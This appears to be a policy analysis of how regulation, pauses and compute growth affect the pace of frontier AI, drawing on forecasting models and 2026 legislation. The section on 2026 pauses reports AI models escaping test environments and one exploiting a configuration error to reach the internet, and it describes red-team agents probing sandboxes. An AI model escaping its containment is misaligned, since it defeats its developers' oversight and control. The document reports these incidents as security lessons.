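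Audit and disclosure rules don't change any of the three terms. A month-long review delays each release by a month but doesn't change the growth rate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed US framework of this kind. Federal evaluators would have to test every frontier model before release but couldn't block it, and if they missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Outsiders have even less power at most AI companies today. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that they can ask, warn or publish but can't stop anything.

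### What the laws and accords require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

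The FLOP thresholds in the EU and California laws determine who has these duties but don't limit how large a model may be. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the market, but that power doesn't cover how fast companies train the next one.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that the laws of California, New York, Illinois, Colorado and Texas will remain the baseline for compliance, because Congress is now much less likely to override them.

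The White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't limit speed either. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't address the pace of development. Turning it into law would make the controls compulsory but leave each company free to choose its speed.

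The November elections haven't changed this so far. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January, and most bills will then need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. The law firm Jones Walker therefore considers Congress unlikely to enact a different AI policy without Trump's signature (*AI After The Midterms*, 2026).

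Some of the bills would act on speed. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes three:

- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public.
- The Human Control Over AI Act, which Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to introduce, would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place.
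- The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

Of these, the FRONTIER Act has the most support from both parties. Its emergency power could stop one developer in a crisis but wouldn't slow the industry's ordinary pace. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to also require audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, but her Republican co-author hasn't yet agreed to the changes.

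### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI has paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company halted some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason, early evidence that its coming model Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

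The second pause began in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it repaired the weaknesses they found. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws in a separate review but hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

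Anthropic's pause was narrower. Its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. Had they stopped all progress, they would have delayed it by 7% of a year, or about one point on the Epoch index. The actual delay was probably smaller, since researchers could still plan experiments and suppliers could still deliver chips. OpenAI paused to repair its security, and ended each pause when it was satisfied with its own repairs. The pauses show that a leading developer can stop training at short notice, but they are poor evidence about a year-long pause. OpenAI doesn't want to be the one to decide on a pause that long. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, by OpenAI, argues that no single lab or company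 should determine the pace of AI.

### The AI Futures Project's options

The most detailed pacing proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In July it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In August the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four tentative options that the US could adopt alone.

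The simplest regulation is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The pause is meant as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume.

Regulation could slow capability research through compute floors, which set minimum shares of a developer's compute for other uses. For example, a developer might have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Because safety and capability research are hard to tell apart, the developer would also have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety compute. If it used that compute for capability work, it would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals.

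Alternatively, a rule could allow developers to do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The AI Futures Project would choose either this rule or the floors. It expects the nine-month wait to allow faster progress than the floors at first and slower progress later, when models are more dangerous.

Its preferred long-run rule is a cap on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might allow each company a 1% chance of causing existential catastrophe per month. A company with safer methods could then go faster. But the assessors would have to be competent and able to resist company pressure, whereas auditors can check compute shares fairly mechanically.

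The group is confident that strong pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether to begin now.

### Why halving research buys only four months

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built several models on these proposals. They cover a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at a speed of

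dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K)

K is the developer's total compute and x is the share it uses for capability research. φ(F) measures how productive research is with the current model, and it rises tenfold over the period. Compute doubles every six months. At full speed the developer uses half of it for research, and takeoff lasts 18 months. Gan's solution for other shares, with the length T in years, is

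2^T = 1 + √(0.5 / x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Cutting the share of compute used for research from 50% to 25% would stretch 18 months of progress to 22.1 months. The speed of progress scales with the square root of research compute, so halving that compute leaves 71% of the speed. That alone would stretch the 18 months to 25.5, but compute keeps growing, and after six months the developer has as much research compute as it had before the cut.

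The table shows the length of takeoff in months at other shares. The last column applies the same square root to a fixed stock of chips.

| Share of compute for capability research | Compute doubles every six months | Compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 18 | 18 |
| 25% | 22 | 25 |
| 7.7% | 30 | 46 |
| 5% | 33 | 57 |
| 0.06% | 69 | 520 |

The AI Futures Project's floors leave 5% of compute for capability research, and takeoff then lasts 33 months. The project also assumes that published safety research would help capability as much as another 5% of compute would, and with 10% in total, takeoff lasts 28 months. So a rule that removes 80 to 90% of research compute delays the end of takeoff by 10 to 15 months. The delay would be longer if money, chips or electricity slowed the growth of compute.

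Gan's figure of 69 months for a common rule comes from the last row. The figure is high because labs would choose a deeper cut if the rule bound all of them. A given cut has the same effect whether or not the rule binds every lab, so a common rule that only halved research would also give 22.1 months.

In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan measures risk by adding up the monthly chances of catastrophe over the whole period. Labs deciding together would accept another month of delay if it lowered this total by at least 0.25 percentage points, the loss from waiting. A racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3 points, including 7.5 because it could lose the prize to a rival and 0.5 because its rivals bear part of the danger it creates. Labs acting together therefore cut research to 0.06% of compute, while racing labs stay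 at 50%.

If one lab alone cut its research to 0.06%, it would achieve little. Its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and would still finish in 20 months according to the formula.

All these results depend on inputs that Gan assumed. The 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the square root, the growth of compute and the 50% share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose 50%. The model therefore can't show that competition makes real labs race. It also leaves out labs' earnings from customers in the meantime, which would make a cut to 0.06% much less attractive. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, labs acting together would keep 0.72% for research, and takeoff would last about 48 months. If they could accept at most a year of delay, it would last 30 months.

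The 22-month figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the danger or the contest. Even if research speed rose in proportion to compute, halving the share would extend 18 months to only about 23.

The effect of a risk cap is harder to predict. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that rules on compute shares fix the development dates but leave the risk uncertain, while a risk cap fixes the risk but leaves the dates uncertain. If safety research were half as productive as the model assumes, one such cap would delay development by 25 months. At a quarter of the assumed productivity, the delay would be 52 months. The regulator would also have to know the risk, which nobody can measure directly.

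### Developers outside the rule

A US rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who could catch up while American companies waited. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and a pause would leave fewer new ones to copy. The US could also speed up again if China came close.

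*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a model from these estimates. In it, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This isn't independent support for the AI Futures Project's estimate, because Gan fitted the model to it. The model is more useful for showing how quickly this margin shrinks. If both countries agreed to pause but kept adding chips, then after two years the follower could secretly catch up in 5.7 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start of the pause. Export controls that kept the follower short of chips would make catching up take longer.

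A domestic rule could delay frontier progress by about a year at most. An international agreement could delay it longer, but inspectors would have less and less time to detect violations.

### Compute that piles up during a pause

Chips keep arriving during a pause in research. In Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses for the first 12 months resumes with four times as much compute. Under the same equations, it finishes takeoff only about five months late. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff when an international agreement ends. The project considers this less of a problem for domestic rules, which would not last as long. A government could also lift the limit in steps, so that research didn't get all the new chips at once.

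Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate regardless of regulation, which is doubtful over several years. Developers buy chips partly to sell better models, so a long pause would give them less reason to order more. But Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so chips would keep arriving for at least the first year. The objection to pauses is therefore strongest for those lasting about a year.

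### Better algorithms and a fixed cap

A cap on training compute weakens as developers learn to do more with each FLOP. Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP and algorithmic efficiency triples every year. After three years, a permitted run could match one that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP when the cap began. If efficiency rose tenfold a year instead, it could match one that would have needed 10³⁰ FLOP. To keep capability constant, governments would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency rose.

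Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, but the highest is for catching up with existing models, so it applies to a cap only if someone has already trained a model above the level the government wants to allow. A cap imposed before then should lose its effect more slowly, which is a good argument for acting early if governments want a cap at all.

Developers could also get round a cap by training one model across many clusters that are each too small for inspectors to monitor, or by letting a permitted model reason for longer. Barnett suggests limiting the memory or size of unmonitored clusters, though this would make enforcement more intrusive. Holding progress back for more than a few months would probably also require restricting research. Governments might interview the fairly small number of people who can advance the frontier, but that would be far less effective if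 AI systems could do the research.

The cap alone would slow some of this research, because researchers couldn't test ideas that require runs larger than the cap. However, a cap on the size of each run doesn't limit the number of smaller experiments, so a developer could use its growing stock of chips to search for methods that work at permitted sizes.

### Light rules and faster adoption

Supporters of light regulation see it as an advantage that such rules would hardly slow progress. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that light rules can address the main concerns about AI without sacrificing innovation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure how much automated research would speed up AI capabilities. Their institute proposes preparing for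 a slowdown without starting one, for example by having the US and China develop ways to verify an agreement.

Some rules might even speed up adoption. Banks and hospitals might buy AI more readily if an outside auditor had checked it, although this is a guess.

The case is stronger for compute floors. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers. A floor requiring 70% would multiply that share by at least 2.6. Demand already exceeds what Anthropic can supply, so it could probably sell much of the extra capacity, perhaps at lower prices. Existing models would then spread faster, and new ones would take longer to arrive. But the added revenue could pay for more chips, which would increase research compute even if research's share stayed fixed.

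## What do long-run forecasts predict when compute growth slows?

Forecasters with much the same data disagree about how much AI progress would slow if compute growth slowed, mainly because they disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on compute growth. If researchers can find better algorithms only by running more experiments, a compute slowdown would hold back algorithms as well as training runs. If AI systems can do much of the research on existing chips, AI progress would slow less.

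### From compute growth to the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out the case in which compute drives everything. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. If the relationship is a power law,

Y = k × (A × C)^γ

where k and γ are constants. With growth measured on a logarithmic scale, this gives

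growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C)

For algorithms they use the research equation introduced earlier, with experimental compute as the only input. In its steady state, algorithmic efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. They also assume that developers split their research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, so that both grow at the same rate g. Then

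growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Everything in front of g is constant, so halving compute growth halves the growth of the horizon. (On a logarithmic scale, half of fourfold growth is twofold growth.)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use a λ/β of about 0.95. If compute grows fourfold a year, the formula gives a horizon doubling time of 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR found for 2019 to 2025. If compute grows only twofold a year, the doubling time is 13.6 months.

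They chose a power law because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates over those years. If γ had been changing, the horizon trend would have bent even though compute grew steadily.

Almost half of the predicted slowdown comes from slower algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by only about a quarter. Accounting for human researchers changes the forecast less. When Whitfill and colleagues include OpenAI's staff, which has been growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But investors who cut spending on chips might also cut spending on hiring, and then the slowdown would be close to 50% again.

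### The test on Llama and Qwen

To check that γ is constant, Whitfill's team compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members had the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, each family should form a straight line, and the lines should have the same slope. The team ran Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's horizons from other benchmarks.

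A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 91% of the variation that remained after the team gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level. The slope, γ, was 0.454, which means that ten times the compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold.

However, the lines flattened at the top. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so larger models had less text per parameter. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%, but a curve that keeps flattening explained 97%. Whitfill and colleagues don't regard the test as decisive because it covers only two model families. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it provides no evidence for the assumption that better algorithms depend on experimental compute, which accounts for almost half of their result.

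The same data imply that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37.

### One month of work in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending plans, as the press reported them in September 2025. In this projection, compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly. They forecast that models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than on the old trend. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it is further from one month when the slowdown begins. If returns to compute are flattening, the delays are longer. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two.

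Both inputs are now out of date. OpenAI has since expanded its compute plans, which should delay the slowdown or make it milder. Horizons have also been doubling about every four months instead of every seven.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. Going from a 16-hour horizon, the longest that METR could reliably measure in May 2026, to 167 hours takes

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

At four months per doubling, that takes 13.5 months, or 27 months if the growth rate halved immediately. With the older seven-month doubling time, it would take 24 months, or 47 with the halved growth rate.

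The date of the slowdown matters as much as its size. If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and keeps doubling every four months, it will reach one month of work in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 plans starts. The slowdown would delay longer tasks. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, would arrive in spring 2029, eight months later than without the slowdown.

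But the formula can't easily explain why horizons began growing faster. With the values above, a four-month doubling time requires compute to grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's planned research spending for 2025 implied compute growth of about 2.5-fold, including gains from better chips. Most of the acceleration therefore probably came from something other than compute growth.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks the likely cause of the faster horizon growth is reinforcement learning, which developers began to scale up rapidly in 2024. Since that pace can't last, he expected horizon growth to fall back towards its long-run average. If the cause is instead AI's help with research, the faster growth could last longer, and Whitfill's model would overstate the delay from a compute slowdown.

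### Forecasts built on rising investment

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute to 2030. The largest models would then use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. The study treats algorithms mainly as ways to use more compute, but calls this a key uncertainty. It predicts that by 2030 AI will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description. It doesn't predict when AI will match skilled humans at every cognitive task, because existing benchmarks may leave out the hardest tasks.

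Epoch AI's figures suggest that the compute used in frontier training runs couldn't keep growing 4.5-fold a year much beyond 2030. Epoch expected the total stock of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year and estimated that a frontier run occupied about 2.5% of it. At those rates, one run would occupy 72% of the stock after five years, or 36% if runs also got 15% longer each year. The stock tripled in 2025, which leaves more room, but a single run still can't grow faster than the stock for long.

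Training runs can't keep getting longer either. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier training compute has been growing 4.8-fold a year, but would have grown only 3.2-fold a year if every run had lasted exactly a year. If training compute growth slows to that rate while experimental compute keeps growing 4.8-fold a year, horizon growth would fall by about 13% under Whitfill's formula.

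Edelman and Ho's argument about longer waits, from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is more pessimistic than *AI in 2030*. *AI in 2030* mostly examines whether the trend is feasible, and lists a change in investor sentiment among the things that could end it, since a physically feasible trend can still stop for lack of funding.

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*, calculates AI investment instead of taking it as an input. An imaginary planner chooses how much the world spends on AI to maximize people's consumption over time. AI automates work, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Research has diminishing returns, and expanding quickly costs more.

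In GATE, hardware progress improves only new chips, while software progress also improves those already installed. Companies that stopped buying chips would therefore still benefit from better software but not from better hardware.

GATE is a poor guide to whether investment will slow, because its planner doesn't have to persuade lenders to fund it. Users can switch on an option for uncertain returns, which makes large early investments less attractive. Without that option, the results are hard to believe. The default settings gave world economic growth of 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3%, according to the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Epoch AI warns that GATE's outputs depend on the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts.

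*GATE* projects enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even when research returns are modest. But it assumes that enough compute and innovation can automate any task, which is much of what the forecast is supposed to establish.

### Forecasts that include research feedback

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI speeds up its own development. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a developer would rather keep than all its human software engineers. The original version extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute this needs, then projects when a developer will have that much. AI automates coding first, and later also chooses experiments and interprets the results, a skill the project calls research taste.

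The model already assumes that compute and staff will grow more slowly in future. Lowering those two growth rates moved its median forecast about a year later than in the project's previous model. Treating experimental compute as a requirement for research added about another year.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that they cut their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly earlier dates again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

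The August update adds a method that doesn't need time horizons. It extrapolates the speed-up that AI gives human programmers, minus one, so that no speed-up counts as zero. Kokotajlo puts the present speed-up at twofold, the doubling time at five months and the level for an automated coder at 20-fold. This quantity must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. He got a similar date by extrapolating from company revenue. He is somewhat more confident because the two dates agree, but he chose the inputs for every method himself, and the speed-up figures rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff.

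These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, so they exclude pauses and strict regulation. Their compute inputs date from December 2025, and Halstead has since raised his estimate of how much companies will invest.

The project has also run the model with training and experimental compute frozen. With Kokotajlo's settings, the automated coder arrived in 2030 if compute kept growing, in 2039 if it stopped growing at the start of 2027, and in March 2031 if it stopped at the start of 2029. The later freeze causes a much shorter delay because the developer has bought most of the compute it needs by then.

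A simplified version of the calculation explains the nine-year delay. Experimental compute provides about 70% of the growth in research effort, and human labor provides the rest. After a freeze, algorithmic progress therefore slows gradually towards 30% of its former speed, averaging about half its former speed over the first dozen years. If algorithms had supplied half of all progress and training compute the other half, total progress would average about a quarter of its former speed.

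This is close to Whitfill's result. In the long run, 30% of half the progress would remain, or 15%. In Whitfill's version with staff, halving compute growth removes 45% of horizon growth, so freezing compute would remove about 90% and leave 10%. The main difference is that Whitfill and colleagues ignore the years when research still benefits from chips the developer already has.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) removes most of the detail from the AI Futures model and still reaches an early date. It assumes compute keeps growing at current rates. In the model, software efficiency improves by a factor of between 1,000 and 100 million by 2035. The predicted date depends most on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows.

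### Slower views and expert panels

Ord's forecast of appreciable slowing from 2027 is based on weaker returns to compute, so it could prove correct even if developers keep buying chips at the present rate. In the debate recorded by Tremlett and Ord, he adds that METR's time horizon might not show the slowdown, because developers can spend more on inference in tests that ignore cost. A rising horizon in 2027 would therefore be only weak evidence against his forecast, and the cost of completing a task of fixed length would be a better test.

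*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would stay fast even if AI's share of the economy stopped growing. Algorithms would still improve threefold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would rise tenfold every 1.6 years. But this assumes that improving algorithms doesn't require growing experimental compute. If research compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, Whitfill's figures would give a tenfold rise every 3.5 years.

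The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 doesn't choose between these views.

Expert panels give much later dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey that spring. Assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, is 2047. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

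Answers in such surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for machines able to take over every occupation.

| Forecast | Compute | Algorithms | Research feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Slows from about 2028 | Depend on experimental compute | None | One-month tasks at 50% in 2033, not 2029 |
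| Epoch AI, to 2030 | Grows 4- to 5-fold a year | Improve alongside compute | Could break the trend | Training runs 1,000 times larger by 2030 |
| *GATE* | Chosen by a planner | Depend on research spending | Extra output pays for research | AGI in 2034 with median settings, according to the AI Futures Project |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Growth slows gradually | Depend on experiments and labor | AI automates coding, then research taste | Automated coder in mid-2028 or mid-2030 |
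| The same model, frozen compute | Stops growing in 2027 | Slow down gradually | Continues on existing chips | Automated coder in 2039, not 2030 |
| METR | Grows at current rates | Ideas get harder to find | AI takes over research tasks | 99% of AI research automated in about 2032 |
| International AI Safety Report | Several paths | Several paths | Possible | Slowdown, continuation or acceleration by 2030 |
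| Ord | Buys less capability | Could provide a new way to scale | Not part of the argument | Appreciable slowing from 2027 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Left to each forecaster | Left to each forecaster | Left to each forecaster | AGI in 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The dates in the last column aren't directly comparable, because an automated coder is a much less demanding milestone than AI that outperforms professionals in every desk job.

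### How two older compute forecasts have done

In 2022 CSET warned that the growth of training compute would soon slow and might already have begun to. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model of 2012, an average increase of 5.3-fold a year. CSET argued that this couldn't continue because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and traffic between so many processors was difficult to manage.

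The slowdown didn't come when CSET expected. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data to May 2024, finds that compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year after mid-2020. All three obstacles were real, but budgets were still small enough that companies could multiply them many times over, and the money also paid for more chips and better networks.

Training runs did grow more slowly after GPT-4, because reasoning methods offered a cheaper way to improve models than scaling up pre-training. CSET hadn't listed this as a possible reason for a slowdown. It was right that developers would turn to other methods, but it doubted that these could fully make up for slower compute growth. Capability on the Epoch index has risen faster since April 2024 than it did before.

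In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, the opposite of CSET's conclusion.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | Abu Dhabi plans a 5 GW campus, the top of the range Epoch AI considered |
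| Power across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | Epoch AI's later figures imply over 50 GW for US AI by 2030, up from about 30 GW |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, but memory is scarce |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Reinforcement learning has reduced the need for new text |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Still well above any known run |

Epoch AI's forecast has held up well so far. Its central estimate for chips assumed that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for training in 2030. At recent growth rates, the world's total stock will reach that number by the end of 2027, though most of those chips won't be used for training. Epoch AI also said everything depended on investors being willing to provide hundreds of billions of dollars, and they have been.

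Epoch AI's ranking of the constraints looks less accurate. It expected power to run short first and chips second, but by late 2026 memory seems to be the tighter limit. Companies found ways around slow grid connections, such as generating their own power, but the only way to make up for missing memory chips is to build more factories.

If the largest training run so far used 10²⁷ FLOP, training compute would have to grow about 3.8-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. That rate is within the historical range, but developers may choose not to attempt such a run and instead use the compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

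Forecasts of AI capabilities have been revised in both directions. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute then grew and algorithms improved faster than it assumed, and with updated inputs it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Progress has been slower than the scenario *AI 2027* described, and its creators estimate that it has gone at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

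When the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mostly because AI speeds up research less in the new model before coding is fully automated. The project says these changes to the model altered its views more than all the evidence that had arrived since April.

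## Does heavier spending give a lasting lead?

A developer that outspends its rivals can train larger models and run more experiments, so it usually reaches each new level of capability first. But its rivals also benefit from better chips and algorithms, and each tenfold increase in compute removes less of a model's error than the one before. Researchers disagree about whether the leader eventually loses its advantage for these reasons, largely because they measure that advantage differently.

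### The case that leads shrink

Gundlach and colleagues' *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* compares two developers that each start with a $1,000 training budget. The follower's budget stays fixed, while the leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. Both get the same gains from better chips and algorithms. With the growth rates used earlier, the follower's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold.

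The scaling law introduced earlier turns this into a gap in loss after t years:

gap = 1070 × C₀^(−α) × (3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

C₀ is the starting compute, about 10²⁰ FLOP, and α is the exponent, 0.155. The floor of 1.7 cancels out because it is the same for both developers.

At first the leader's loss falls faster and the gap widens. Later the leader has little reducible loss left to remove, so the follower's loss falls faster. The gap peaks when the two are falling at the same speed:

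ln(14) × 14^(−αt) = ln(3.92) × 3.92^(−αt)

Solving for t gives

t = ln[ln(g_h × g_alg × g_i) / ln(g_h × g_alg)] / (α × ln g_i)

where g_h, g_alg and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. With α at 0.155, the peak comes after 3.3 years. With Kaplan's older exponent of 0.057, it comes after about 9.

The gap in loss peaks after 3.3 years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much as the follower and its loss is 0.20 lower. After ten years the leader is spending 336,000 times as much, but its loss is only 0.09 lower. The convergence is slow, and the gap takes 17 or 18 years to shrink to a tenth of its peak. By then the leader would be spending almost $5 trillion on training, which no company could do, but the gap also closes if the leader's spending stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues tried slowing or halting the growth after five years and found that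 it made little difference.

They also consider a user with a fixed budget for running models rather than training them. The cost of running a model of given ability had been falling at least ninefold a year. When models are trained in Chinchilla's proportions, training compute rises with the square of model size, so a ninefold fall in cost is like an 81-fold rise in training compute. On these assumptions, the user can soon afford the best model available. But the user may be renting that model from the leader, so this version of the argument doesn't show that other developers can build frontier AI.

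Gundlach and colleagues raise three doubts about their own argument. They think the gap closes because every model approaches the same target, the patterns in human text. But reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things that aren't in that text, and they are unsure whether the argument applies to models trained this way. A small difference in average loss can also hide a large difference in ability, since only a few words in a large body of text test whether a model can do arithmetic. And when two AI systems compete directly, the slightly better one may win nearly every time. The first doubt matters most now, because developers have made reinforcement learning a much larger part of frontier training.

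### One pair of developers, two measures

In their 2026 reply, Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three people who wrote the earlier paper, show that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. It must eventually close on any measure with a maximum, such as 100% on a test. Without a maximum, it closes only if the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The Epoch index rises with the logarithm of compute, so a developer whose compute keeps growing faster should pull further ahead on it every year. On METR's time horizon, which rises with a power of compute, the lead should grow exponentially.

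Their example starts with two developers level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's horizon doubles every seven months. The follower gets the same gains from hardware and algorithms but doesn't raise its spending, so it moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their growth rates give these results:

| Years from start | Leader's 50% horizon | Follower's 50% horizon | Leader's success on one-hour tasks | Follower's success on one-hour tasks |
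|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 6 | 123 hours | 4.9 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 8 | 1,320 hours | 18 hours | Over 99% | 92% |
| 10 | 14,300 hours | 67 hours | Over 99% | 97% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Two customers could judge the gap between the same two models differently and both be right, because they need different things. A customer who wants one-hour jobs done reliably would see a large difference in year four and hardly any in year ten. A customer who wants to hand over the longest possible project would find the leader three times as good in year two and more than 200 times as good in year ten.

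A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so extra computing power doesn't help anyone who only wants to beat humans. It can still help against another chess program. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some rewards depend only on rank. For example, if a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins it even when its margin is tiny.

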